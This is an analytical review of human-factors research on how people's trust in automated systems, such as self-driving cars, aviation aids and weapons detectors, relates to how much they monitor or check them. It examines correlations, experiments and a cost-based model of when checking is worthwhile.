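In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey propose that complacency and automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice without weighing other evidence) both come from how people distribute attention. An operator with several tasks shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones, which suffer immediately if neglected. Complacency therefore appears mainly under multiple-task load. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

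Their account includes a feedback loop. An operator who pays less attention usually suffers no consequences, because the automation usually works. This encourages the operator to pay even less attention, until noticing a failure interrupts the loop.

Bagheri and Jamieson's simulation shows how inattention can sustain itself by making the automation seem more reliable than it is. In a block with 16 malfunctions and two automation failures, a participant who catches only one failure, and never learns about the other, could reasonably conclude that the automation corrected 15 of the 16 malfunctions, or about 94%, when the true figure is 87.5%.

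Parasuraman and Manzey's account implies that attention falls as trust rises, without a peak. The feedback loop might make the decline steeper at high trust, since the people who trust the automation most are also the least likely to discover a reason not to. But they describe the process without giving an equation, so a straight decline would also fit. Their account also concerns people who have automation running while other tasks compete for their attention. It applies less clearly to people who distrust automation so much that they ignore it.

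### When a person can reject the output

Some people can also ignore the automation, an option that the checking rule leaves out. Imagine an aircraft mechanic whose scanner reports that a part is sound. The mechanic can fit the part, scrap it, or measure it by hand, which always shows whether it is cracked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fitting a cracked part costs 90, scrapping a sound one costs 10, and scrapping a cracked one costs nothing.

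Let *p* be the mechanic's belief about how likely the scanner's report is to be right, which stands in here for trust. Fitting the part without measuring it has an expected cost of 90(1 − *p*), and scrapping it without measuring has an expected cost of 10*p*. A mechanic who doesn't measure will choose whichever is cheaper. Measuring removes that cost altogether, so the most that a measurement can be worth is

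*V*(*p*) = min(90(1 − *p*), 10*p*)

| Believed accuracy (*p*) | Expected cost of fitting unmeasured | Expected cost of scrapping unmeasured | Value of measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

A mechanic who thinks the scanner is right half the time would scrap the part, and measuring it could save only 5. One who thinks the scanner is right 99% of the time would fit the part, and measuring could save only 0.9. Measuring could save the most, 9, for a mechanic who believes the scanner is 90% accurate, because fitting and scrapping are then equally bad.

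To turn this value into a rate of checking, suppose that the cost of measuring is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, depending on how busy the mechanic is. A mechanic who measures whenever the value exceeds the cost will measure 50% of parts at *p* = 0.5, 90% at *p* = 0.9 and 9% at *p* = 0.99. The result is a lopsided inverted U, in which checking rises slowly over most of the scale and falls steeply in the last tenth.

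Pauker and Kassirer made a version of this argument for medicine in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). They considered a doctor who can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test, and showed that testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Similarly, if measuring always costs the mechanic 4, it is worthwhile only when *p* is between 0.40 and about 0.96.

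A less accurate check narrows that range. Suppose measuring finds only four in five cracks but never flags a sound part as cracked. Measuring is then worth 7.2 at *p* = 0.9 and nothing below about *p* = 0.64, because a mechanic with so little trust in the scanner would scrap the part even after a clean measurement.

The peak is at *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the loss from wrongly accepting and *b* is the loss from wrongly rejecting. The formula does not include the scanner's true accuracy, so the mechanic's peak is at calibrated trust only if the scanner is 90% accurate. People who weigh the two mistakes differently will have peaks at different levels of trust, and averaging their results could blur or hide the peak.

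For alarms, the penalties are reversed. Responding to a false alarm may carry a penalty of 10 and ignoring a real one a penalty of 90, which moves the peak down to *p* = 0.1. Above that point, which is nearly the whole scale, people should verify alarms less as they trust them more. Drnec and colleagues describe this side of the curve. They write that when false alarms are common, people spend time verifying alarms before they respond, and that alarms right less than 75% of the time lead to excessive monitoring.

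Hospitals may offer some evidence that distrust can also reduce monitoring. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes clinicians who receive so many unspecific drug warnings that they come to distrust them and override many. If they override the warnings without looking into them, they are paying little attention to a system they distrust. But an override does not show whether the clinician checked the warning first, and researchers should not combine studies of different alarms in different workplaces into a single curve.

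The peak disappears if the person cannot reject the output without checking it. Suppose a workshop rule requires the mechanic to fit every part the scanner passes, unless a measurement reveals a crack. The mechanic can no longer scrap a part on suspicion, so a measurement is worth 90(1 − *p*) at every value of *p*. This value falls in a straight line as *p* rises, from 45 at *p* = 0.5 to 9 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.9 at *p* = 0.99. Above *p* = 0.9, measurements are worth the same with or without the rule, so researchers could not distinguish the two situations by studying only very trusting mechanics.

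Whether to expect a peak therefore depends on what participants are allowed to do and which glances the researcher counts. A user of a decision aid can usually disregard its advice. A driver who switches the automation off still has to watch the road, so low trust might reduce glances at a display that only shows what the automation is doing, but not glances at the road. If an experiment requires drivers to keep the automation on, even this reason to expect a peak in display glances no longer applies.

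### A claim about level of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, is a framework for deciding what to automate. It reports no experiment on trust and no inverted U, although Wong and colleagues cite it as reporting one "between trust and level of automation". The paper divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For decisions, the paper gives a scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human.

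They ask designers to consider how each choice would affect workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. They discuss trust mainly because unreliable automation lowers it. They advise against high levels of decision automation where the automation is imperfect and a mistake would be serious. Wong and colleagues may have had that advice in mind when they wrote that moderate automation supports appropriate reliance in clinics, but the advice is a design recommendation, not a measured curve of trust.

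Even a genuine inverted U of this kind would show how trust changes with the amount of automation, not how attention changes with trust. Suppose people rate their trust at 3 for slight automation, 5 for moderate automation and 3 for full automation, and look 14 times when their trust is 3 and 8 times when it is 5. Trust then follows an inverted U as automation increases, but attention still falls as trust rises.

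The same caution applies to another curve that Wong and colleagues describe, in which trust peaks after two or three years of using AI and is about 18% lower among people with more than five years' experience. They suggest that the most experienced users know the system's limits better. If so, these users may well check more than people in their third year, as a simple model in which attention falls as trust rises would predict.

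## Studies that relate trust ratings to looking and checking

The simplest test of these predictions is to ask people to rate their trust in an automated system, record how often they look at it or check its work, and correlate the two. A correlation ranges from −1 (a perfect straight-line decline) to 1 (a perfect straight-line rise). The best-known studies of this kind found negative correlations, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less.

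### The case for an inverse relationship

In the classic study, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996), operators supervised a simulated pasteurising plant and rated their trust in its automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered them, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they did not. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more.

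*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* found a correlation of −0.41 between trust and monitoring, according to a review in Patton (2023). The sample was only six people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.60, which is compatible with a strong decline in monitoring as trust rises, no relationship or a fairly strong increase. Patton also lists two correlations between trust and use from the same paper, 0.71 and −0.16, each based on six people.

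FORRT, a community that promotes open research methods, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry on this study, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists a single replication, from 2021, and marks it "failed". The finding that failed to replicate was Muir and Moray's conclusion that trust in a machine rests at first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. In the replication, undergraduates ran a simulated pasteuriser with various errors, and dependability was the best predictor of their trust throughout. They also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original operators.

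The replication's abstract mentions no test of monitoring, so the failure is evidence neither for nor against the inverse relationship. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) used the pasteuriser again in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, another attempt to find out whether trust begins with faith.

Better evidence comes from a driving simulator study, *Keep your scanners peeled* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2016), in which 35 people did a visually demanding task while a highly automated car drove itself. Those who reported more trust tended to monitor the automation less often. Patton gives the correlation as −0.25 for dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, and −0.27 for situational trust, which depends on the circumstances. Both correlations are weak, with trust accounting for about 7% of the differences in monitoring. With 35 people, both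 confidence intervals run from about −0.55 to just above zero.

*Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* also reports that people with more trust in an automated vehicle monitored the road less. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, 48 drivers could watch variety shows or news videos during an automated drive, and the high-trust group paid more attention to the videos. However, the researchers divided the drivers into only two groups, so comparing the group averages can show whether attention was higher or lower with more trust, but not whether the relationship is curved.

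The pattern also appears outside vehicles. *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* describes people playing a cooperative cooking game with AI partners that were clumsy, rigid or adaptive. Less gaze allocation was associated with higher trust across all the partners.

### What happens when reviewers combine the results

Patton's review mainly concerns whether people who trust automation also use it, and it treats monitoring separately. It found only four correlations between trust and monitoring:

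| Study | People | Behaviour recorded | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray | 6 | Looking | −0.41 |
| Hergeth and colleagues, dispositional trust | 35 | Looking | −0.25 |
| Hergeth and colleagues, situational trust | The same 35 | Looking | −0.27 |
| Pak and colleagues | 45 | Requesting more information | 0.35 |

The three eye-movement correlations average −0.31. They come from 41 people, since two of the correlations are from the same drivers. Adding the experiment that Pak and colleagues published in 2012 weakens the average to −0.14 and raises the number of people to 86.

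Both figures are simple averages, so Muir and Moray's six operators count as much as Pak's 45 participants. If the studies are weighted by number of participants instead, with Hergeth's two correlations averaged, the mean is about −0.28 for the eye-movement studies and 0.05 for all the studies. The overall average therefore changes sign with the weighting, and neither version is a good estimate of a general relationship between trust and monitoring.

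Patton argues that Pak's experiment may concern a different kind of relationship. Its participants could click for more information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion. Clicking, reading and understanding the information takes much more effort than glancing at a display. This difference is a good reason to consider the studies separately, but effort alone would explain why people seldom click, not why people who trust the automation more click more often.

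One possible explanation is that, as with the mechanic's scanner in the previous section, checking can rise with trust when people can reject advice without checking it. Pak's participants had that option, so their positive correlation could mean that they were on the rising side of a peak. But it could also mean that the extra information usually confirmed the advice, and those who looked at it came to trust the automation more. A single positive correlation cannot distinguish these explanations or show that checking falls again at higher trust.

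A larger review by Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) covered 22 articles. About half found a negative relationship between trust and monitoring, and about half found none. Small samples could produce this split even if the relationship were the same in every situation. If the true correlation were always −0.27, a study of 53 people would have a roughly even chance of finding a statistically significant negative correlation. The chance would be about 30% with 30 people and 80% with about 105.

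In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) measured 30 young men's trust before a simulated drive, then compared how long each man looked at the instruments in a semi-automated and a fully automated car. Trust did not correlate reliably with the difference. However, with 30 people a correlation has to reach about 0.36 in either direction to be significant, and the strongest correlation between trust and any of their measures of driving and monitoring was 0.34. The study could easily have missed a relationship as strong as the one in Hergeth's study.

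The type of automation had a much larger effect in the same experiment. The men had been told to monitor the semi-automated car from a tablet beside the instrument cluster, and they spent 32% of their viewing time on the instruments. The fully automated car displayed its status on the windscreen, and in that car they spent 7% of their viewing time on the instruments. Instructions and the position of a display can evidently change where people look without any change in trust.

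Workload can do this too. Patton describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people looked at the automated task less as their workload increased, but their trust stayed the same. In a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, a heavier workload reduced both looking and trust. A plot of the averages from Karpinsky's experiment that left out workload would show attention rising with trust.

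### How monitoring can change trust

Monitoring can also affect trust. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a missed target and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. The people who detected them had also looked at the central sensor feed longer and more often.

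Such changes in trust can create an inverse correlation even if trust has no effect on monitoring. Imagine 100 operators who all start with a trust rating of 5. Half of them look often, for reasons unrelated to trust, and half look rarely. The automation then fails once, and 80% of the frequent lookers notice, compared with 20% of the others. Everyone who notices lowers their rating to 3, and everyone else raises it to 6. The frequent lookers finish with an average rating of 3.6 and the others with 5.4. A researcher who measured trust only at the end might conclude that trust had made the second group inattentive.

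The timing of the ratings matters in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005). In this experiment, 253 students spent 20 minutes searching X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with help from an automatic weapons detector. The detector was right about 85% of the time for some students and 65% for others. At first, students could choose whether to switch it on, but they used it too rarely for Drzakowski to study how they monitored it. She therefore made it run on every bag for about half of the sample, and her analysis of monitoring covers 124 of these students.

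Drzakowski's abstract reports "positive and significant effects" of trust on both use and monitoring, but the direction is wrong for monitoring. In the regressions, higher trust after the task was associated with less monitoring, with standardised coefficients of −0.54 and −0.36 for two versions of the measure. The conclusion also describes trusting people as more likely to use the detector and less likely to monitor it.

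Another table in the thesis might raise doubts about the direction, because the group labelled "low trust" has a higher average trust rating than the group labelled "high trust". The labels are probably swapped. Students with higher ratings used the detector more and liked it more, which would be strange if high scores meant distrust.

Trust before the task predicted monitoring much less well, with coefficients of −0.12 and −0.15, neither of them statistically significant. Students who caught the detector's mistakes may have then lowered their ratings, as Foroughi's participants did. Or the early ratings may have been a poor measure of trust during the task, since students had seen only a one-minute demonstration. The results fit either explanation, so they are weak evidence that trust reduced monitoring.

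Drzakowski's measure of monitoring is also indirect. She counted how often students disagreed with the detector, both as a share of all bags and as a share of the bags it got wrong. A student who examined an image carefully and then agreed with the detector was therefore not counted as monitoring. The image stayed on the screen during the detector's five-second scan, so even a trusting student had little else to look at.

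The first version also depends on the detector's accuracy. A perfect screener would disagree with the worse detector on 35% of bags and with the better one on 15%, even while paying equal attention to both. The second version corrects for this by counting only the detector's mistakes, and it gave the weaker coefficient, −0.36.

### Patterns of looking and decisions to use automation

Two studies from aviation research are relevant, although neither measures how much people monitor. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalysed data from people doing several tasks in a simplified flight simulation. They calculated gaze transition entropy, which measures how unpredictably a person's gaze moves from one area to another:

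*H* = −Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *pᵢⱼ* log₂ *pᵢⱼ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of looks at area *i*, and *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that someone looking at area *i* will look at area *j* next. With three displays, a person who always looks at them in the same order has an entropy of 0, because each move is certain. A person who is equally likely to move to either of the other two displays has an entropy of 1, even though both people may give each display a third of their looks.

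People's gaze was more random (higher in entropy) when they had more performance-based trust, meaning trust based on what the automation does. Trust based on how the automation works or why its designers built it had no such correlation.

More random looking could mean that trusting people scanned the displays less systematically, or that they spread their attention more widely. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, found that entropy fell in a similar simulation when a manual tracking task needed more continuous attention. High entropy might therefore mean that someone had more attention to spare for the other displays, including the automated one. Kohn and colleagues note that earlier attempts to infer trust from patterns of eye movement gave inconsistent results. The reanalysis suggests that trust is related to how people look,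 but it doesn't show whether trusting people look at the automation more or less.

In the other study, from the US Army, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*) had 17 Army aviators manage four simulated tasks at once. The aviators could hand any task to the automation at any time, or wait for a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. They rated their general tendency to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each of four trials.

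Neither rating reliably predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they followed its prompts. The type of task mattered more, as the aviators chose to delegate resource management in 59 of 68 cases but system monitoring in only 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

With 17 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. More importantly here, it measured use of the automation, not monitoring. Ranes and colleagues suggest that using the automation did not make the work feel easier because the aviators kept monitoring it. That is plausible, but the researchers did not analyse the eye movements they recorded. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a companion study of 24 aviators, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues did analyse how long people looked at automated tasks.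 However, they treated looking time as one of several measures of trust, which assumes the relationship between trust and looking that is in question here.

Ranes and colleagues also write that optimal trust lies between undertrust and overtrust. They associate low trust with constant, unnecessary monitoring and high trust with complacency, which implies that attention falls across the whole range as trust rises. People perform best with the automation at middle levels of trust, so the inverted U describes performance rather than attention.

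### What a correlation can reveal about shape

Since a correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line, it can miss a curve completely. Suppose that people's trust ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 7, and that the number of looks is 14 − (trust − 4)²:

| Trust rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 5 |

Trust determines the number of looks exactly, yet the overall correlation is zero because the rise in looks up to a rating of 4 cancels out the fall above it. The correlation is 0.96 among people with ratings from 1 to 4 and −0.96 among those with ratings from 4 to 7.

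Some of the null results in Lee and Gutzwiller's review could therefore hide an inverted U. But if attention commonly peaked at moderate trust, studies of wary people should find that attention rises with trust. The review's results split evenly between negative and null, so few if any of its studies found such a rise. This is a reason to doubt that the peak is common, though not a conclusive one, because volunteers for automation experiments may rarely be wary enough to show the rise.

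Another, more ordinary cause of null results is imprecise measurement. If the true correlation is −0.50, but only 80% of the variation in trust ratings and 50% of the variation in looking is real rather than random error, the expected measured correlation is −0.50 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about −0.32. Gaze data from a short drive could well be that noisy, since a single lorry or road sign can attract several extra looks.

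A narrow range of trust can also produce a null result. If the ratings in a sample vary only half as much as they do in the wider population, a correlation of −0.50 shrinks to about −0.28. This could easily happen when all the participants are students who have just watched the same demonstration. Some null results may be correct, because trust has no effect on looking in the situation studied.

A negative correlation is more informative about the shape of a relationship when the researcher also reports the range of trust. The average trust ratings of Drzakowski's students after the task ranged from 1.17 to 4.28 on a five-point scale, with a mean of 2.57, so the sample included many people with low trust. If disagreement with the detector had peaked symmetrically near the middle of those ratings, the correlation would have been close to zero, but it was −0.54. Disagreement could still have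 peaked near the bottom of the scale, and the decline could have been straight or curved. To find out, a researcher would need to plot the individual results or add a squared trust term to the regression, as Cai and colleagues did in their driving study.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

All the correlations in Patton's table compare different people. They can show whether trusting drivers look less than wary drivers, but a designer usually wants to know what happens when the same driver comes to trust the car more. The answers can differ, as in this invented example of four operators, each observed on three days:

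| Operator | Trust on each day | Looks on each day | Average trust | Average looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 2, 3, 4 | 8, 6, 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Hugo | 3, 4, 5 | 11, 9, 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Ines | 4, 5, 6 | 14, 12, 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Jonas | 5, 6, 7 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 6 |

Each operator looks two fewer times for every extra point of trust. Yet the operators' averages rise from Gita to Ines and then drop, forming an inverted U that peaks at a trust rating of 5. Ines may look most often because she is the most conscientious of the four, or because she has the lightest workload. A designer who relied on the averages would expect Gita to look more often as her trust increased, but she would look less often.

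Conversely, if each operator's attention peaked at a different level of trust, the averages might show a flat line or a steady decline.

Two studies fit the idea that people watch a system less as they learn to trust it. Hergeth and colleagues found that monitoring decreased as trust increased during the session. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) found that performance-based trust in an automated signalling system rose with experience, while people looked less often at the task it supported.

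The passage of time could also explain a link between trust ratings and monitoring. As a session goes on, people get tired, learn where to look and become absorbed in their other tasks, which can all change how much they monitor. Their trust may also grow over the same period because the automation keeps working. To separate the effects of time and trust, researchers have to change trust or reliability for some people and not for others, while keeping the length of the session the same.

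## Experiments and field studies in which trust or reliability changes

Researchers can raise or lower people's trust in an automated system, or change the system's reliability, and then measure how much people monitor it. But most of these experiments compare only two conditions, which is too few to show whether monitoring follows a curve such as an inverted U.

### Why a test of shape needs three levels

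An experiment with a low-trust group and a high-trust group can show which group looks more often, but not whether the relationship bends between them, because a straight line can join any two points. In the invented inverted U from the first section, a researcher could not find the peak by comparing only two ratings. Comparing ratings of 1 and 4 would show looks rising from 8 to 18, comparing 4 and 7 would show them falling from 18 to 2, and comparing 1 and 6 would show almost no difference.

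A third level makes a bend visible. If *L*, *M* and *H* are the average numbers of looks at low, middle and high trust, and the three levels are equally spaced, a simple measure of the bend is

*B* = *L* − 2*M* + *H*

The next table applies it to the same invented shapes at ratings of 1, 4 and 7.

| Shape | Looks at 1, 4 and 7 | *B* | Is the middle higher than both ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight decline | 20, 11, 2 | 0 | No |
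| Decline that steepens | 20, 16, 2 | −10 | No |
| Decline that flattens | 20, 6, 2 | 10 | No |
| Inverted U | 8, 18, 2 | −26 | Yes |

*B* is negative for both the steepening decline and the inverted U, so demonstrating a peak also requires showing that people in the middle look more than people at each end.

The levels must also be far enough apart. At ratings of 5, 6 and 7, the inverted U gives 15, 9 and 2 looks, which is close to a straight decline. Detecting a bend also takes about three times as many people per group as detecting a difference of the same size, because *B* has a larger standard error. If each group's average has a standard error of one look, the standard error is about 2.4 looks for *B* and about 1.4 for the difference between two averages.

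Most importantly, a test of the inverted U has to compare levels of trust. The experiment by Tang and colleagues compared levels of automation instead. The share of viewing time that drivers spent on the instruments peaked at the middle of three levels, but only because it was 0.4% in manual driving, where there was no automation to monitor. The two automated versions also differed in their instructions and displays. Drivers rated their trust only before driving, so it is unknown how much they trusted each version.

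### Making the automation better or worse

The most common way to change trust is to change reliability. Wang (2018), in *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, assigned people to one of two simulated automated cars, one that drove perfectly and one that drove poorly. People in the perfect car reported more trust, and the gaze measure was negatively related to trust. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), as described in Sato's (2020) *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, ran two experiments that each compared two levels of reliability, 87% and 98% in one and 87% and 99.7% in the other. With the more reliable automation, people reported more trust and did worse at demanding monitoring tasks.

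All of these studies are hard to interpret because reliability changes how much monitoring is warranted as well as how much people trust the automation. Under the simple checking rule described earlier, a person should check half as often when failures become four times rarer. Someone whose trust matched the improvement exactly would report more trust and monitor less, without being complacent. Failures also attract attention directly, so a driver looks up when the car swerves, regardless of how much they trusted it beforehand.

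*Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* suggests that reliability can affect monitoring independently of trust. In this 2018 experiment, people completed three 30-minute trials of a flight simulation with automation that was 50% or 90% reliable. They monitored less well with the more reliable automation, but trust seemed to have little effect. One possible reason is that reliable automation fails less often, so people get less practice in finding failures.

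A researcher could separate the effects of trust and reliability by varying them independently. Suppose three groups of drivers are told that their car fails rarely, sometimes or often, respectively. Half of each group then drives a car that fails once every 50 minutes, and the other half one that fails once every 200 minutes. Comparing the three descriptions among people with the same car would show the effect of trust, if the descriptions produced three levels of trust. Comparing the two cars among people who heard the same description would show the effect of reliability. The drive would have to be fairly short, because drivers would gradually learn how often their car actually fails.

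In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched three automated displays at once that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention roughly equally between the displays and detected failures almost equally well on all three. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

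The three displays failed in 30%, 15% and 5% of cases. If they had the same number of cases and their failures were equally serious, a person following the checking rule would divide checks among them unevenly, at about 47%, 33% and 19%. Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum, which scores misses as a share of each task's failures, would be closer to an even split.

The paper's explanation is that people form a single level of trust in the whole system, which Lee and See would call low functional specificity. If that is right, the experiment had three levels of reliability but only one level of trust, so the flat result is not evidence about the shape of the relationship between trust and attention. It does show that varying reliability does not dependably create several levels of trust in the same person.

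### Trust and monitoring around a failure

*How Can I Trust You?* tracked trust and monitoring more closely. Forty drivers made three simulated motorway trips of about 15 minutes each. While the car drove itself, they could watch YouTube on a tablet. Eight times per trip, they answered a spoken question by rating their trust from 1 to 7.

The first trip was sunny and uneventful. On the second, the researchers added heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. They also told drivers that half of their payment depended on how well they drove, although everyone received the full amount. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77. Drivers took manual control an average of 3.3 times, up from 1.3, and the share of time they spent looking at the video instead of the driving task fell from 42% to 27%.

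These are large changes in the expected direction, but they give only two data points. If the relationship were a straight line, drivers with a trust rating of about 4.7, halfway between the two averages, would spend 35% of their time on the video. If monitoring peaked there, they would spend less than 27%. The experiment had no condition in between, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

The second trip also warranted more monitoring, because rain and swerving made an accident more likely and the payment made a mistake more expensive. Drivers could reasonably have looked up more often even if their trust had not changed. All the drivers made the two trips in the same order. The paper argues that this made the observed result less likely, because trust and reliance usually grow with use. That is a fair point about trust, but drivers may also have looked up more because they were bored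 with the videos by the second trip.

On the third trip, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the trip for half of the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among the drivers with early failures, trust dropped at once and then recovered over several ratings. Monitoring rose when the car failed but fell again just as quickly, and at the end of the trip it did not differ reliably from its starting level. If monitoring depended only on trust, it should have returned to normal as slowly as trust did. A simple explanation is that drivers looked up because the car was swerving and went back to their videos when the swerving stopped.

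This suggests that monitoring and trust did not change together, but the evidence is too thin to prove it. Only 19 drivers contributed gaze data to the comparison, so a small lasting increase in monitoring could have gone undetected. Drivers also rated their trust 10 and 90 seconds after each event, but the gaze data were averaged over whole minutes, so it is hard to match a particular rating with a particular amount of looking. With better matching, a trip like this could provide data at many levels of trust, because each driver's rating falls and then climbs back. The analysis would still need to separate the effect of trust from the effect of the swerves themselves.

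### Changing what people hear about the automation

Researchers can change trust without changing reliability by keeping the automation the same and varying only what people are told about it. In one simulator experiment, 40 drivers took a 17-minute motorway trip in a car that could drive itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Before the trip, some read or heard information meant to promote trust, and the others received information meant to lower it. The trust-promoted group looked less at the road and the instrument cluster, and more at a secondary task. When drivers had to take over to avoid a collision, this group did so 1.15 seconds later on average than the other group. Six drivers in the trust-promoted group hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

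This is the strongest evidence in this section that trust itself reduces monitoring, because both groups faced the same situations, which warranted the same amount of looking. But information about a car's limits may also work as an instruction. A driver who learns that the car can miss obstacles might watch the road more because the experimenter seems to want that. The experiment also had only two levels, so it doesn't show how monitoring changes between them, and monitoring could rise before it falls.

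*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) reports an experiment on trust in scheduling software. According to The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015), 48 people supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles that searched an area for hostile forces. A deliberately imperfect algorithm scheduled the vehicles' work. During training, one group read favourable comments about the software from earlier users, another read complaints, and the third read nothing. Trust ratings were higher after favourable comments and lower after complaints.

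The three groups did not differ reliably in overall performance. But among people who often played computer games, those who had read complaints performed 10% better than those who had read favourable comments. Gamers who had not read complaints tended to trust the algorithm too much at first, and the sceptical gamers did more to correct its decisions.

The experiment has the three groups needed to test the shape of the relationship, but the results concern how well people carried out the mission rather than how often they looked at the algorithm's work. Correcting a schedule also differs from checking it, since a careful operator might inspect a good schedule many times and never change it. Among gamers, the experiment may have produced only two levels of trust, because those who read nothing started out overtrusting the algorithm, just like those who read praise.

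Instructions do not always change trust. In *Trust rises, attention falls* (2026), 55 drivers with no hands-on experience of partial automation received minimal instructions, an explanation of what the system could do, or an explanation of its limits. They then took a 15-minute automated motorway drive and rated their trust at four points. Trust rose in all three groups, and the type of instruction made no difference, so the experiment did not produce groups with different levels of trust to compare. The four ratings show how trust developed, but the passage of time could also explain the fall in attention that the title mentions.

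### Letting the operator decide

The US Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues varied how the automation took over a task. Twenty-four aviators managed four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, responding to lights, tuning radios and keeping fuel tanks at the right level. When their estimated workload became too high, the system either suggested automating a task (a "voluntary" handoff) or took it over (a "forced" handoff). The experiment also varied whether a panel displayed the workload estimate and the system's thresholds. Each aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations. The automation's reliability stayed the same, at about 85% for tracking and 80% for the other tasks.

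Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs increased trust and reduced "over-monitoring", meaning time spent looking at a task that the automation was performing. Handoffs had a reliable effect on the combined trust measures (p = 0.002), but those measures included looking time, with less looking scored as more trust. When analyzed separately, looking time differed reliably for only one of the four tasks, fuel management (p = 0.049), and aviators' answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ reliably.

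The table below shows the average rating of the system's performance and the share of looking time spent on fuel management while that task was automated.

| Panel | Handoff | Rated trust in performance (1–7) | Looking at automated fuel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Forced | 3.87 | 18.0% |
| Visible | Forced | 4.03 | 33.3% |
| Hidden | Voluntary | 4.14 | 12.4% |
| Visible | Voluntary | 4.24 | 13.6% |

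The four conditions differ too little in trust to test for an inverted U. Their trust ratings are within 0.4 points of each other on a seven-point scale, and the differences could be due to chance. The rise in looking from 18% to 33% and the drop that follows, seen when the conditions are ordered by trust, are therefore not good evidence of a curve.

"Over-monitoring" also implies a known amount of monitoring that would have been enough, and the experiment did not establish one. In the forced conditions, aviators could not take a task back, so watching the automation did not let them correct its mistakes. But the system could return the task at any moment, and an aviator who had been watching the fuel levels would be better prepared, so some of the extra monitoring may have been sensible. The result is useful to designers because it shows that people may watch automation less when they choose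 when to use it, but it does not show that greater trust was the reason.

### Changing workload

So far, less trust has usually gone with more monitoring. But in Karpinsky and colleagues' 2018 experiment, a heavier workload reduced both trust and visual monitoring. Students tracked a moving target by hand while monitoring a simulated aircraft's engines with the help of a warning system that was 70% reliable. The extra workload came from making the tracking harder.

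Later papers from the same research group explain this in two incompatible ways. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, write that workload reduces trust and that this loss of trust then reduces attention. In his thesis, Sato suggests that busy people see too little of the warning system's behaviour to develop trust in it, so the loss of attention comes first. If the first explanation is right, attention rises with trust in this situation, as it does on the left side of an inverted U. If the second is right, the result is not evidence of how trust affects attention.

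Sato's own experiment provides a little evidence. It added a fuel task, and half of the participants were told to prioritize tracking, the other half to treat the tasks more equally. The analysis covered 34 people, who each performed one 20-minute block with easy tracking and one with hard tracking. In each block, the warning system gave 28 correct alarms and 12 false ones.

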